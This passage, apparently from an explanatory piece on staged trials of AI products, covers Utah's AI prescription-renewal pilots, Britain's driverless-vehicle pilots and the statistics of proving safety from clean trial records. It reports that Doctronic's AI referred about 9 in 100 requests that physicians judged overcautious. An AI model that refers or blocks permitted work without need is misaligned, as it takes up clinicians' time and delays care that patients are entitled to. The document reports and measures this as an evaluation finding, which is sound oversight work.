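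Even this careful scope includes one of the worst hazards. A 60-year-old having a heart attack may arrive with normal measurements and complain of indigestion. Nothing in the table excludes that patient, and excluding everybody with indigestion would leave the nurses to identify these heart attacks without the AI. The hospital needs evidence that the AI and the nurse together catch such cases. Staff also cannot always tell when a patient is outside the scope. For example, a patient may not know she is pregnant. Conditions inside the scope will change too, such as when a flu epidemic alters the mix of patients, and the hospital would have to audit the software's behaviour after release to notice the effect.

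The fallback depends on having enough nurses. Suppose a nurse needs five minutes to sort a patient alone and two minutes to confirm the AI's result, and 30 patients arrive in an hour, a quarter of them outside the scope. With the software, sorting them takes about 83 minutes of nursing time, which two nurses can manage. If the software stops, the same patients need 150 minutes, but the nurses have only 120, so the queue grows by six patients an hour. The table therefore needs another row for staffing. The hospital could limit the software to hours with at most 24 arrivals, which two nurses can sort without it, or keep a third nurse on call whenever more are expected. Keeping a third nurse on call would give up some of the savings that probably persuaded the hospital to buy the software.

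## How limited trials are designed, and what they have found

A limited trial is real use that an organisation restricts in order to learn whether wider use would be safe. For example, a hospital that has carefully defined the operating scope of its triage software still has to find out whether the software is safe within that scope. It can learn part of this from old records, but the rest requires using the software on real patients, and a limited trial keeps that first use small.

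### What a trial limits

The organisers can limit the place, the users, the tasks, the number of cases and the duration. The triage software might run at one desk, with six trained nurses, for the 60 complaints on the menu, until it has sorted 500 patients or three months have passed. If the software has a hidden fault, the cap on cases limits how many people it can hurt, and the short list of tasks limits how badly it can hurt each of them. Keeping the trial at one desk also makes it easier to monitor.

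The organisers also need rules for when to expand, pause or end the trial. A stage gate is a condition, set in advance, that the product must meet before they widen its scope or loosen supervision. It should specify a measure, a number of cases and a pass mark. A stopping rule specifies a result that pauses or ends the trial, such as a single patient needing resuscitation after the software ranked them as routine. A named person with the authority to refuse should decide whether the product has passed.

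Setting these rules early matters because people who have put months into a trial can usually find a reason to continue. A result of 94% looks rather good if nobody set a pass mark, even though it would have failed a pass mark of 95%.

### From silent running to autonomous use

Trials also differ in what happens to the product's output.

| Mode | What happens to an output | What the mode can't show |
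|---|---|---|
| Silent running | The organisers record it, but nobody acts on it | How people behave once they see it |
| Supervised use | A person approves or rejects it before it takes effect | How the product performs without that person |
| Reviewed use | It takes effect at once, and a person checks every case afterwards | Harm that appears after the check |
| Autonomous use | It takes effect, and people check only a sample and any reported problems | Rare faults outside the sample |

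The invented hospital could have run its sepsis software silently for a month, hiding its recommendations from the doctors and comparing each one with what they ordered. The software would have put no patient at risk. Some doctors would have heard from the ambulance crew about fluids already given and ordered less, and repeated disagreements with the software might have led somebody to the gap in the records. But a silent trial cannot measure automation bias, because the doctors see no output to defer to.

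Reviewed use makes sense only where somebody can still undo a mistake. A physician who finds a wrong prescription the next morning can phone the pharmacy to correct it. Nobody can undo a collision, so a driverless car has no such stage between testing with a safety driver who can brake and driving without one. Instead, its developer has to limit the car's speed, where it drives or the size of the fleet.

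### Doctronic's prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is running one of the best-documented trials of this kind. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can waive a state rule for one company for up to 12 months if the industry's regulator also signs. The office's first clinical agreement was with Doctronic, a telehealth company that wanted its AI to renew prescriptions. Both sides signed it in October 2025 (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, 2026). The service began in December and charged $4 a renewal (Becker's Hospital Review, *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*).

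A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The system looks up the patient's latest prescriptions in Surescripts, a network of pharmacy records, and asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent changes in health. It then recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days, or passes the case to a physician. It can't start a new drug or change a dose.

The drug list had about 190 entries. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) says the list excludes controlled substances, injectables, short-course antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is not strict. The list included chlorthalidone, a diuretic, and the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. The same memo proposes requiring a recent blood test for patients on chlorthalidone and current laboratory values for those on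 either blood thinner.

The agreement has three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a Utah physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends renewals itself and physicians review every one afterwards.
3. After that, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month.

In the terms used above, Doctronic moves from supervised to reviewed to autonomous use, with no silent running. The company's main advance evidence of clinical accuracy was its own study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the system's treatment plans matched those of clinicians in 99.2% of cases. Diagnosing a sore throat is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood thinner, so the study is weak evidence of how well the system handles renewals. One of the founders nevertheless called the system "infinitely safer than a human doctor".

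The weakest part of the design is the gates between phases. The agreement lists benchmarks for each phase, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass marks. Another benchmark, the share of eligible requests that the AI approves, goes up if the AI sends fewer doubtful cases to a physician. The agreement also doesn't name any event that would require the state to end it, though the state can do so at any time for any reason.

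The state has since changed the first gate. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group, and only with the office's approval. This is an improvement because, under the old rule, 250 patients who mostly took statins could have been enough to allow unsupervised renewals of blood thinners. The drug list has at least nine classes, so if these are the groups, physicians will have to check at least 2,250 renewals in advance before all of them can advance.

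### What the first months showed

About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that neither the company nor the public had told the office of any serious safety incident. Doctronic had analysed the cases in which its system and the physicians disagreed, which were rated from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside team that tried to trick the system found potential weaknesses, but the office thought they were unlikely to harm ordinary users.

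The state then published results for the first five months, which TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It passed the other 28% to a physician, who thought this appropriate in 69% of them and overcautious in the rest. Out of every 100 requests, that works out as follows:

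| What the AI did | What the physician thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | Agreed | 66 |
| Recommended renewal | Wanted more information, such as a laboratory result | 6 |
| Passed the case to a physician | Appropriate | 19 |
| Passed the case to a physician | Overcautious | 9 |

TechTarget reports percentages but not the number of cases, and the percentages are much weaker evidence if there were few cases. The six in the second row could represent six patients or sixty.

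Those six matter most for safety. In the first phase, the physician can ask for the laboratory result before the patient gets the drug, but in the second, the renewal would already be at the pharmacy. The nine overcautious referrals took up someone's time, and the office says reducing them is not urgent.

The 91% is also hard to interpret because physicians judged whether a renewal was appropriate using the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a recent fall, or the patient forgot to mention one, the AI and the physician might both approve a blood thinner without knowing about the fall, and the case would count as agreement. The doctor in the invented sepsis ward made the same kind of mistake. A better test would have a second physician interview a sample of patients without seeing the AI's notes.

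However, perfect agreement may be the wrong target. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides prepared for its medical board, says that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. If so, some disagreements reflect differences between doctors rather than errors by the software. Patients would learn more from a count of the renewals that a panel of doctors considered unsafe.

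The trial has produced less evidence of benefit. The state's memo cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year in connection with not taking their medication as prescribed, so a service that stops people running out of tablets could save lives. But most of the measurements that would show whether it does are due in later phases, so the office may have to decide whether to loosen supervision before it knows how much patients benefit.

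### The dispute with the Medical Licensing Board

The board that licenses Utah's doctors learned of the trial only after the system was live, even though the company's proposal had presented the trial as a chance for the board to learn and promised to share the results with it. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter calling for the state to suspend the programme immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They argued that every refill needs a new clinical decision about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who go without one can stay on outdated treatment for years.

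The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the heads of the AI office and the licensing division said the trial was "already operating safely at the standard of care" because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. They added that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, that the board's role was advisory, and that they could still change or cancel the trial. They also complained that the board had written its letter outside a public meeting.

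The board's chair, Alan Smith, had already told the AI office's director in March that he feared nothing would happen "until we have some deaths", according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). Doctors can't keep their patients' prescriptions out of the trial, because the state leaves that choice to the patient.

The state had the better argument on suspension. As long as a physician checks each renewal first, the risk to patients is probably close to that of an ordinary clinic, where a busy doctor may approve a queue of refills after a glance at each. But that argument applies only to the first phase, and the trial is meant to move on to renewals without that check. The American College of Physicians objected to this later step, urging the board to oppose autonomous renewals until there is clear, independently validated evidence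 that they are safe.

The AI office's memo, written two weeks later, has the same flaw. In it, the office considered whether to require Doctronic to see each patient's full medical record, which would show laboratory trends, new diagnoses and drugs that another doctor has stopped. A pharmacy network shows little more than which drugs the patient collected. The office decided that Doctronic should encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, and should ask those who decline why.

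The office gave three main reasons for not requiring a record. Requiring one would exclude many people who lack a regular doctor, about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. Pharmacists and telehealth doctors already renew prescriptions without the full record. And the drug list, together with the physician's review in the first phase, had already removed much of the risk. The first reason is strong. The second is weaker, as the memo partly admits, because an emergency refill from a Utah pharmacist is normally a stopgap, and a full record helps most in long-term illness. The third weakens when the first phase ends, because the drug list remains but the physician's advance review does not. The office could have kept the soft rule for renewals that a physician reviews in advance and required a record, or a recent appointment, for the rest.

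The board won some changes. The state removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, after members raised concerns about it, and also dropped the headache drug butalbital. The memo proposed screening questions about bleeding before each refill of a blood thinner, and regular physician visits for patients on the riskier drugs. The board now has a working group that discusses proposed trials with the AI office.

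### Liability and creeping scope

Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford University, raised two further objections in the journal *JAMA Health Forum*. According to TechTarget, she found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if the AI's errors injure patients. She also warned of "scope creep", in which a company changes a product significantly after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again.

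The first criticism was well founded. Doctronic's public terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The agreement with the state preserved patients' right to sue, but a patient who read the terms might not have known that. In its May memo, the AI office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. It now says that companies in its trials may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must either carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or insure themselves.

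The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy presents the physician named on each prescription as the accountable practitioner behind every order. But in the signed Doctronic agreement, the licensing division promises not to enforce its rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a physician whose only role in a renewal is as the named prescriber and who has no direct contact with the patient or other providers. This is fair to the physician, who would otherwise risk their licence over a decision they never saw. But a person who has no control over a decision and faces no professional penalty for it is accountable in name only, so in the later phases the company has to carry the responsibility.

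A trial's scope can creep through changes to the software or to the task. Doctronic's plan includes feeding clinical outcomes back into the AI's training, so the version that later works alone may differ from the one physicians checked for the first 250 patients. The agreement does not require new checks after an update. The state can also widen the task, because the AI office's director may amend the company's plan in writing after consulting the licensing division. So far, publicly known changes have made the trial stricter. A simple safeguard would be to return the product to supervised use for perhaps 100 cases after any material change.

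The state's slides list Mello as a member of its healthcare AI advisory group, despite her criticism.

Doctronic has moved more slowly than it hoped. In July 2026 physicians were still checking every decision, although the company expected to go fully automatic soon, according to an Associated Press report summarised in The Insider's *В штате США Юта ИИ будет выписывать рецепты без надзора человека*. The trial's first term ran until October 2026. The AI office says renewal is not automatic and that it must decide whether to continue the trial.

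### Tighter gates in the later pilots

Utah's trial of Legion Health's AI, which renews some psychiatric prescriptions, has numerical gates, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. The state added three more trials in October 2026, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). One covers refills and another covers pelvic-floor therapy. In the third, Nolla Health's AI goes further than renewing prescriptions a doctor has already chosen and writes first prescriptions for acne.

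Nolla's patients photograph their faces and answer questions about their health. The software scores the acne and picks from eight creams and gels, as HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports. The software may not prescribe pills or treat anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla |
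|---|---|---|---|
| Review before issue | 250 patients at first, now 250 prescriptions per drug group | 250 requests | 100 patients, with two physicians checking each prescription |
| Pass mark | None in the agreement | More than 98% agreement | At least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops" |
| Review after issue | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests, with a 99% pass mark | Next 400 patients, weekly |
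| Later checks | 5–10% a month | Samples, and audits after incidents | At least 10% a month |

Legion's first gate allows at most four disagreements in 250 cases. Doctronic's 91% agreement rate would fail both this gate and Nolla's, if the companies measure agreement in the same way. But pressure to meet a very high pass mark could produce the automation bias that the review should guard against. If two careful psychiatrists would disagree about one case in 20, the software can reach 98% only if reviewers accept some decisions they would otherwise dispute.

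Nolla's gate partly addresses this problem by separating ordinary disagreements from dangerous ones. A hard stop is a rule that the software must never break, such as the ban on treating pregnant patients, and missing even one blocks the advance, whatever the agreement rate. Nolla also has a firmer stopping rule, under which a severe adverse event pauses autonomous prescribing and returns every case to a physician. The gate's sample size is less clear, because the state asks for these results across "hundreds of cases" while the first stage has only 100 patients.

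The medical board had more influence this time. Nolla met its members before the state gave approval, and the board chose the physician who oversees the reviews. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the company's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, said it had tested the software on more than 10,000 cases beforehand. The head of the American Medical Association, John Whyte, still doubts that AI can meet the standard for practising medicine alone.

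Acne is a sensible place to begin because the most likely side effects are redness and peeling. For the same reason, a good result would provide little evidence about the safety of products that can kill. Fadul hopes to treat patients from the age of 13, and the company is exploring birth control, some forms of which raise the risk of blood clots. Each of these expansions should start again at the supervised stage with its own gate, even if the acne trial goes perfectly.

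About 40 more proposals were waiting when the state prepared its slides. New proposals will also go to outside evaluators whom the AI office approves. The office must foster innovation as well as protect the public, so it helps to have someone else review the evidence before the office decides.

### Britain's driverless pilots

In Britain, a self-driving vehicle "pilot", unlike a "trial", has no safety driver. Under the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), a vehicle doesn't qualify for a pilot if it needs someone to watch the road and intervene, even from a distance. Remote staff may send the car guidance but may not drive it.

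A company therefore can't use a pilot to find out whether its car can drive. It has to show that first. Before the government lets a vehicle run, assessors examine:

- a safety case showing that the car is at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver" and can do the whole driving task without supervision
- evidence that any simulations used in development were suitable for the purpose
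- protection against cyber-attack, safe software updates and equipment that records how the car performs
- the operator's system for managing safety, including plans for incidents, maintenance and checks before each deployment
- remote assistance, including the level of support the cars need, communication delays and what happens if the connection fails
- insurance for the vehicle and its operation.

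Besides reading documents, the assessors visit the operator to see whether staff follow the procedures, and may ask for a demonstration of the driving system. They also assess remote assistance in practice, which is welcome because companies may cite a guide that Waymo's programme met shortly before the San Francisco power cut.

A successful applicant receives a vehicle special order, which exempts the car from rules it can't meet, such as the ban on leaving a vehicle unattended. The order also sets the pilot's restrictions, so limits on place, speed and numbers can differ between companies. Cars without a driver's seat or manual controls will probably not qualify, because the approval rules don't yet allow for them. Tesla's Cybercab, which already carries passengers in Texas, would therefore struggle to enter a British pilot.

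The entry standard is high but hard to apply. Assessors have to judge whether software drives as safely as a careful human before it has driven without a safety driver, and part of the method comes from a United Nations regulation that was still a draft when the department published its guidance. They can still learn a great deal from a pilot that tests with a safety driver don't show, such as how passengers behave alone in a car, how police deal with a car that has stopped, and whether remote staff can cope.

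No British pilot had produced results by early September 2026, and no company had completed the first stage of the permit process in London. The slow start suggests that the assessors are checking applications carefully, or that the companies find it easier to keep a licensed driver in the seat.

### Who agrees to the risk

A patient can refuse to take part in a trial of medical AI. Doctronic's users must acknowledge that they are dealing with AI before it handles their request, and they can ask for a human physician at any point. They also learn how the company will use their data and where to complain. The required disclosures don't include how often physicians have disagreed with the AI, or whether a physician will check the patient's prescription renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. A sentence on each would be easy to add and would help patients understand what they are agreeing to.

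Consent is also weaker when the alternative is poor. Someone with no regular doctor and three tablets left may accept terms that a patient with a good clinic nearby would question. Their agreement still counts, and refusing them the service could leave them worse off. But weaker consent is a reason to make the trial safe enough for people with little choice, and not to use their agreement to justify a lower standard.

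Only the passengers in a road trial choose to take part. Elaine Herzberg had no say in whether Uber tested its car in Tempe, and a cyclist would have no say in a British pilot. One reply is that everybody on the road already accepts risk from strangers, including new drivers. Society allows this because new drivers must meet a minimum standard and carry insurance. The comparison is partly fair, but a software fault can affect a whole fleet on the same day, whereas a new driver's bad habit affects one car.

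Public bodies have to decide on pedestrians' behalf because nobody can ask every one of them. Transport for London, for example, can withhold its consent to a driverless service. Across Britain, officials must also consult the police forces concerned. Because insurance is compulsory, an injured cyclist's compensation should not depend on whether the company can pay.

These arrangements are a reasonable substitute for consent if the local body can attach conditions and later withdraw its agreement. A city might accept 20 cars at up to 30 mph, away from hospitals and fire stations, and ask for evidence on whether the cars block ambulances before it allows 200. Without these powers, its only chance to protect people who never agreed to the trial would be its initial decision, when it knew least about the cars.

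## How much safety a trial can prove

A city that allows 20 driverless cars and sees no collisions for three months has learned something about their safety, but probably less than it hopes. The same is true of a hospital whose triage software has sorted 500 patients without a serious mistake. Both can use school algebra to work out how much they have learned.

### The 3/*n* bound

Suppose that a product fails dangerously in a fraction *p* of cases, and that the result of one case doesn't affect any other. The chance of seeing no dangerous failure is then 1 − *p* in one case and (1 − *p*)ⁿ in *n* cases.

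Nobody knows *p*, but the formula shows which values would make a clean trial unlikely. If software harmed 1 patient in 50, the chance of 250 cases without harm would be only 0.6%. At 1 in 100, the chance is 8%. At 1 in 1,000, it is 78%, so a clean trial is hardly any evidence against a failure rate that low.

Statisticians usually rule out every value of *p* that would have given a clean trial less than a 5% chance, so the largest value left satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. When *p* is small, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is almost equal to e⁻ⁿᵖ, where e is about 2.718. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, *np* must be about 3, and *p* about 3/*n*.

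If the trial produces one failure, the same method applies to the chance of seeing at most one failure, which is (1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. Setting this to 0.05 gives an upper bound on *p* of about 4.7/*n*.

| Cases in the trial | Bound after no failures | After one failure | After two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 6.2% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1.9% | 2.5% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.9% | 1.3% |

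The first stage of Utah's trial of Doctronic has 250 cases. If none of them involved a dangerous renewal, that would show only that fewer than about 1 renewal in 80 is dangerous. If the service went on to renew 100,000 prescriptions a year, as many as 1,200 of those renewals could be dangerous, though the true number could be zero.

"95% confidence" means that a product at or above the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing, not that the product has a 95% chance of being below the bound.

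### What the bound assumes

The calculation assumes that the cases are independent. Suppose that 250 renewals come from 50 patients with five prescriptions each. An error in one patient's record could cause errors in all five renewals, so the trial may provide little more evidence than 50 independent cases, for which the bound is about 6%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) adapts the calculation to tests in which one failure changes the chance that the next test fails.

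The trial also has to resemble later use. A summer trial with six trained nurses is weak evidence of how a product will perform in winter with agency staff. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that engineers had no way to use a result from one setting to predict reliability in another.

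The bound holds only if reviewers notice every failure. If they notice only half, 250 cases with no reported failures support a bound of 2.4% on the failure rate instead of 1.2%. This is a serious problem in medicine, where a patient may come to harm weeks after the reviewer has closed the case. Finally, the product must stay the same during and after the trial, which AI products seldom do.

### Rare disasters

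The bound is useful for common failures, but a product that kills one user in 500 would be a catastrophe. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, applied the same formula to driverless cars. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a driverless car would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that it is no worse. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph, would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

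Demonstrating safety takes more driving if the cars' record is not perfect. If they kill people 20% less often than human drivers do, the fleet would need to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take 500 years, to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. The human benchmark also changes. It was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, and a car that matched human drivers at the start of a long test might be worse than them by the end. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety".

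The distances needed are more achievable than they seemed in 2016. Waymo's cars have since driven roughly 275 million miles with nobody at the wheel. But the company changed the software many times during those miles, and it had to put the cars into public service to accumulate them, so the evidence came too late to inform the first decision to release.

Aviation faced this problem decades earlier, when regulators wanted fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flying hours. That rate still allows about a 10% chance of one such failure among 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Littlewood and Strigini considered an observer who knows only that a system has run for *t* hours without failure. On their assumptions, the chance that it runs another *s* hours without failure is *t* / (*t* + *s*). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure thus has a 50% chance of running another 1,000,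 and a 50% chance of another billion hours without failure requires a billion hours of observation first.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. They calculated that testing one copy would take over a million years, on average, to produce a failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. Engineers have not found a way to solve this problem by testing alone. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for SIL 4, its strictest grade, but acknowledges that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

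Fixing faults as they appear improves reliability more and more slowly. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.26% over the first three versions, but only to 0.08% by the sixth. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to meet an aviation target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that faults that cause frequent failures are found early, so those that remain rarely cause failures. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

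### Counting what was known beforehand

Before a road test begins, engineers have reviewed the car's design, run simulations and perhaps added a simple separate system that brakes for obstacles. Analysts can use Bayesian statistics to take this earlier knowledge into account. They start with a "prior", an estimate of how probable each failure rate seemed before the trial, and update it with the results.

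An assessor may have good grounds for saying "I am 90% sure that the design goal has been met", but hardly ever for assigning a probability to every possible failure rate. Analysts often supply the missing probabilities by choosing a mathematically convenient curve, and when failures are rare, that choice can largely determine the answer. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor supplies only the one statement and then assumes the most pessimistic probabilities consistent with it.

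Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply this to driverless cars. Let θ be the prior confidence that the failure rate is no higher than a goal, ε, and let *p* be the higher rate that the assessor wants to rule out. After a clean trial, the worst case is that a good product only just meets the goal while a bad one is only just worse than *p*, because the two are then hardest to tell apart. After *n* clean cases, the assessor's confidence that the rate is no higher than *p* is at least:

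θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

Take 250 clean cases of triage, with an invented design goal of 1 dangerous mistake in 10,000:

| Prior confidence that the software meets the goal | Confidence that it fails in at most 1 case in 100 | Confidence that it fails in at most 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 75% | 24% |
| 80% | 98% | 83% |

The trial adds a lot of support for the modest claim but almost none for the stronger one, where an assessor's confidence rises only from 80% to 83%. No number of clean cases can support a claim stricter than the design goal, because the prior doesn't specify how likely rates below that goal are.

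For self-driving cars, the method can reduce Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles to 69 million, given 90% prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver. With 10% prior confidence, the requirement rises to 476 million. One of the researchers later acknowledged in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence before it.

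To set a prior such as the 90%, Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, turned out to be free of dangerous faults. For a new kind of AI product there may be no such record, and careful developers have been badly wrong before. The early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance of failing to start properly on each flight, and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. A developer that wants to launch also has a motive to choose a high number, so an outside assessor should set the prior before seeing the results.

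A trial that relies on a strong prior also needs many more miles if someone dies. Suppose the fleet has had one death and the company wants to show that its death rate is below about 4 per billion miles. A Bayesian who began by treating all rates as equally likely would need 1.15 billion miles. The conservative method requires 3.88 billion, even with 90% prior confidence that the fleet meets the goal.

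### Growing exposure in steps

On the first day, a regulator needs to know whether the risk over the next few months is acceptable, not whether the product will be safe for 30 years. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculate how much further use a record of safe operation supports, and call this the "confidence horizon".

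Let *P* be the prior confidence that the product has no dangerous fault at all, and let *x* be the chance that a faulty product would have survived operation so far without a mishap. The chance that it would survive that period and then *k* times as much again is *x*ᵏ⁺¹. Given the clean record, the probability of no mishap in the next period is:

[*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*ᵏ⁺¹] / [*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*]

Nobody knows *x*, so the method uses whichever value gives the lowest answer. If *P* is 90% and the next period is five times as long as the last, that value is about 0.7. The formula then gives (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.12) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7), or about 94%.

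Bishop and colleagues also turn the calculation round to find the prior confidence that a regulator needs if it wants to be 95% sure of no mishap:

| Next period, as a multiple of clean operation so far | Prior confidence needed |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 10 | 93% |
| 100 | 95% |

Expanding a product's use in small steps requires much less prior confidence in its safety than expanding in large ones. For a hundredfold expansion, that prior confidence must be about as high as the confidence the regulator wants, so a clean record adds almost nothing.

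The horizon is shorter when a fleet is growing. With a constant number of vehicles and *k* = 5, one clean year supports five more. If vehicles join at a steady rate, total operation grows with the square of time, so the horizon after one year is √6 − 1, or about 1.45 years. In one example, a company runs five vehicles for two years and then adds ten a month, and its horizon drops to 10 months as soon as production starts. If it instead adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the horizon stays above 15 months.

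Airliners enter service in a similar way. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that the Airbus A320 family had made over 62 million flights, whereas test flights before certification might number about 1,000. Those test flights can help to support a safety claim about a small fleet for six months, but not one about the whole life of the aircraft type. The regulator can then use the experience from those six months to support the next claim.

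The method gives the least protection to people exposed in the first step, because their safety depends almost entirely on the prior. If ten developers are each justifiably 90% confident that their product has no dangerous fault, about one of the ten products will have such a fault, and it will be discovered in public use. A first step without accidents is also weak evidence that the prior was right, because most faulty products would get through it without an accident too. The safety case therefore needs more than the absence of accidents to justify each step.

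A single mishap caused by the product also reduces *P* to zero, and the calculation has to stop. Bishop and colleagues consider stopping reasonable early on, when a serious accident would be a strong warning, but their method can't yet handle the occasional accidents of a large, mature fleet. They think the method is suitable for the whole life of a self-driving mining truck, which has a simple task and software that rarely changes, but they recommend it for cars on public roads only in the early period.

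### Near misses and lesser harms

Most crashes don't kill anyone, so counting crashes instead of deaths gives an answer sooner. Kalra and Paddock calculate that self-driving cars would have to go 1.6 million miles without a reported crash to show that they match the human rate, and their 100 cars would cover that distance in a month. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a discussion among safety engineers, Bishop (2016) argued that crashes may be the more important measure because seat belts and airbags will still protect people when no human is driving. Thomas (2016) replied that the comparison works only if the cars meet the same conditions as human drivers, and equally often.

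The argument also depends on the ratio of crashes to deaths staying the same. Human drivers had about 174 reported crashes for every death. If driverless cars halve crashes by avoiding bumps in car parks, but the remaining crashes are twice as deadly, they kill just as many people. Waymo's incidents involving closed freeway lanes are a reason to take this possibility seriously, because none caused an injury but a slightly different one could have killed a road worker.

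Near misses are even more common, but harder to interpret. Companies have often reported "disengagements", in which a safety driver takes over from the software. Zhao and colleagues think the trend in disengagements is useful for planning tests but oppose using it to support claims about safety. A fall might mean that the software has improved, that drivers have come to trust it and take over less readily, or that the company has moved to quieter streets. Near misses are more useful as warnings than as proof of safety, and a rise in them is a good reason to pause a trial, even before anyone knows how many would have been fatal.

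### Simulation

By 2020, Waymo had driven 20 million miles on roads and over 10 billion in simulation. If simulated miles counted as real ones, they would largely solve the problem Kalra and Paddock identified, that test fleets can't drive enough miles to demonstrate their safety.

Simulation is especially practical for products that make few decisions. Butler and Finelli show that a flight computer receiving ten inputs a second would need over a million years of testing to reach their reliability target. If a system receives one input a day and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, testing to the same target takes about 16 months. Software that advises on sepsis every few hours is closer to the second system.

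But somebody has to know the right answer to each test. Looking back after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible. The doubt now is whether the simulated conditions and the program that marks the answers can be trusted. Doctors disagree about the best treatment for sepsis, so a program that marks millions of recommendations would apply one side's opinion millions of times. A billion simulated patients with complete records would also not reveal the problem of the missing ambulance notes.

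A developer can check a simulator by using it to predict the results of a real trial before the trial begins. Accurate predictions justify some trust in the simulator for similar cases, but a small trial provides little evidence about rare ones. Simulation is most reliable for finding faults, because engineers can confirm each simulated failure by other means.

### Repeated looks and software updates

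Even a correct formula gives the wrong answer if people decide when to stop a trial based on its results so far. Suppose a team wants to show a failure rate below 1.2%. It could do so with 250 cases without a failure, one failure in 395, or two in 525. Each test alone would wrongly pass a product with a 1.2% failure rate about 5% of the time. But if the team checks at 250 cases, continues to 395 if it has found a failure, and then to 525 if it finds another, the chance of wrongly passing that product is about 9%.

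Restarting the count after a failure is worse. Suppose the team makes a repair that does nothing after each failure, then starts again from zero. A product with a failure rate of 1.2% has a 14% chance of producing 250 clean cases within three attempts, and a 40% chance within ten. Before the trial, the organisers should decide how many times they will check the results and how many restarts they will allow. They should also use a stricter test at each check and report every attempt, including those that ended early.

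Real repairs cause a different problem because they change the product. On a strict reading, only the cases since the last update count. If a hospital updates its software after the first 300 of 500 clean cases, the bound for the new version is 3/200, or 1.5%, instead of 0.6%. Littlewood and Strigini give a reason to be this strict even when the update was small and probably an improvement. They warn that there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair can do, and that only a long clean run afterwards can show that a repair was good.

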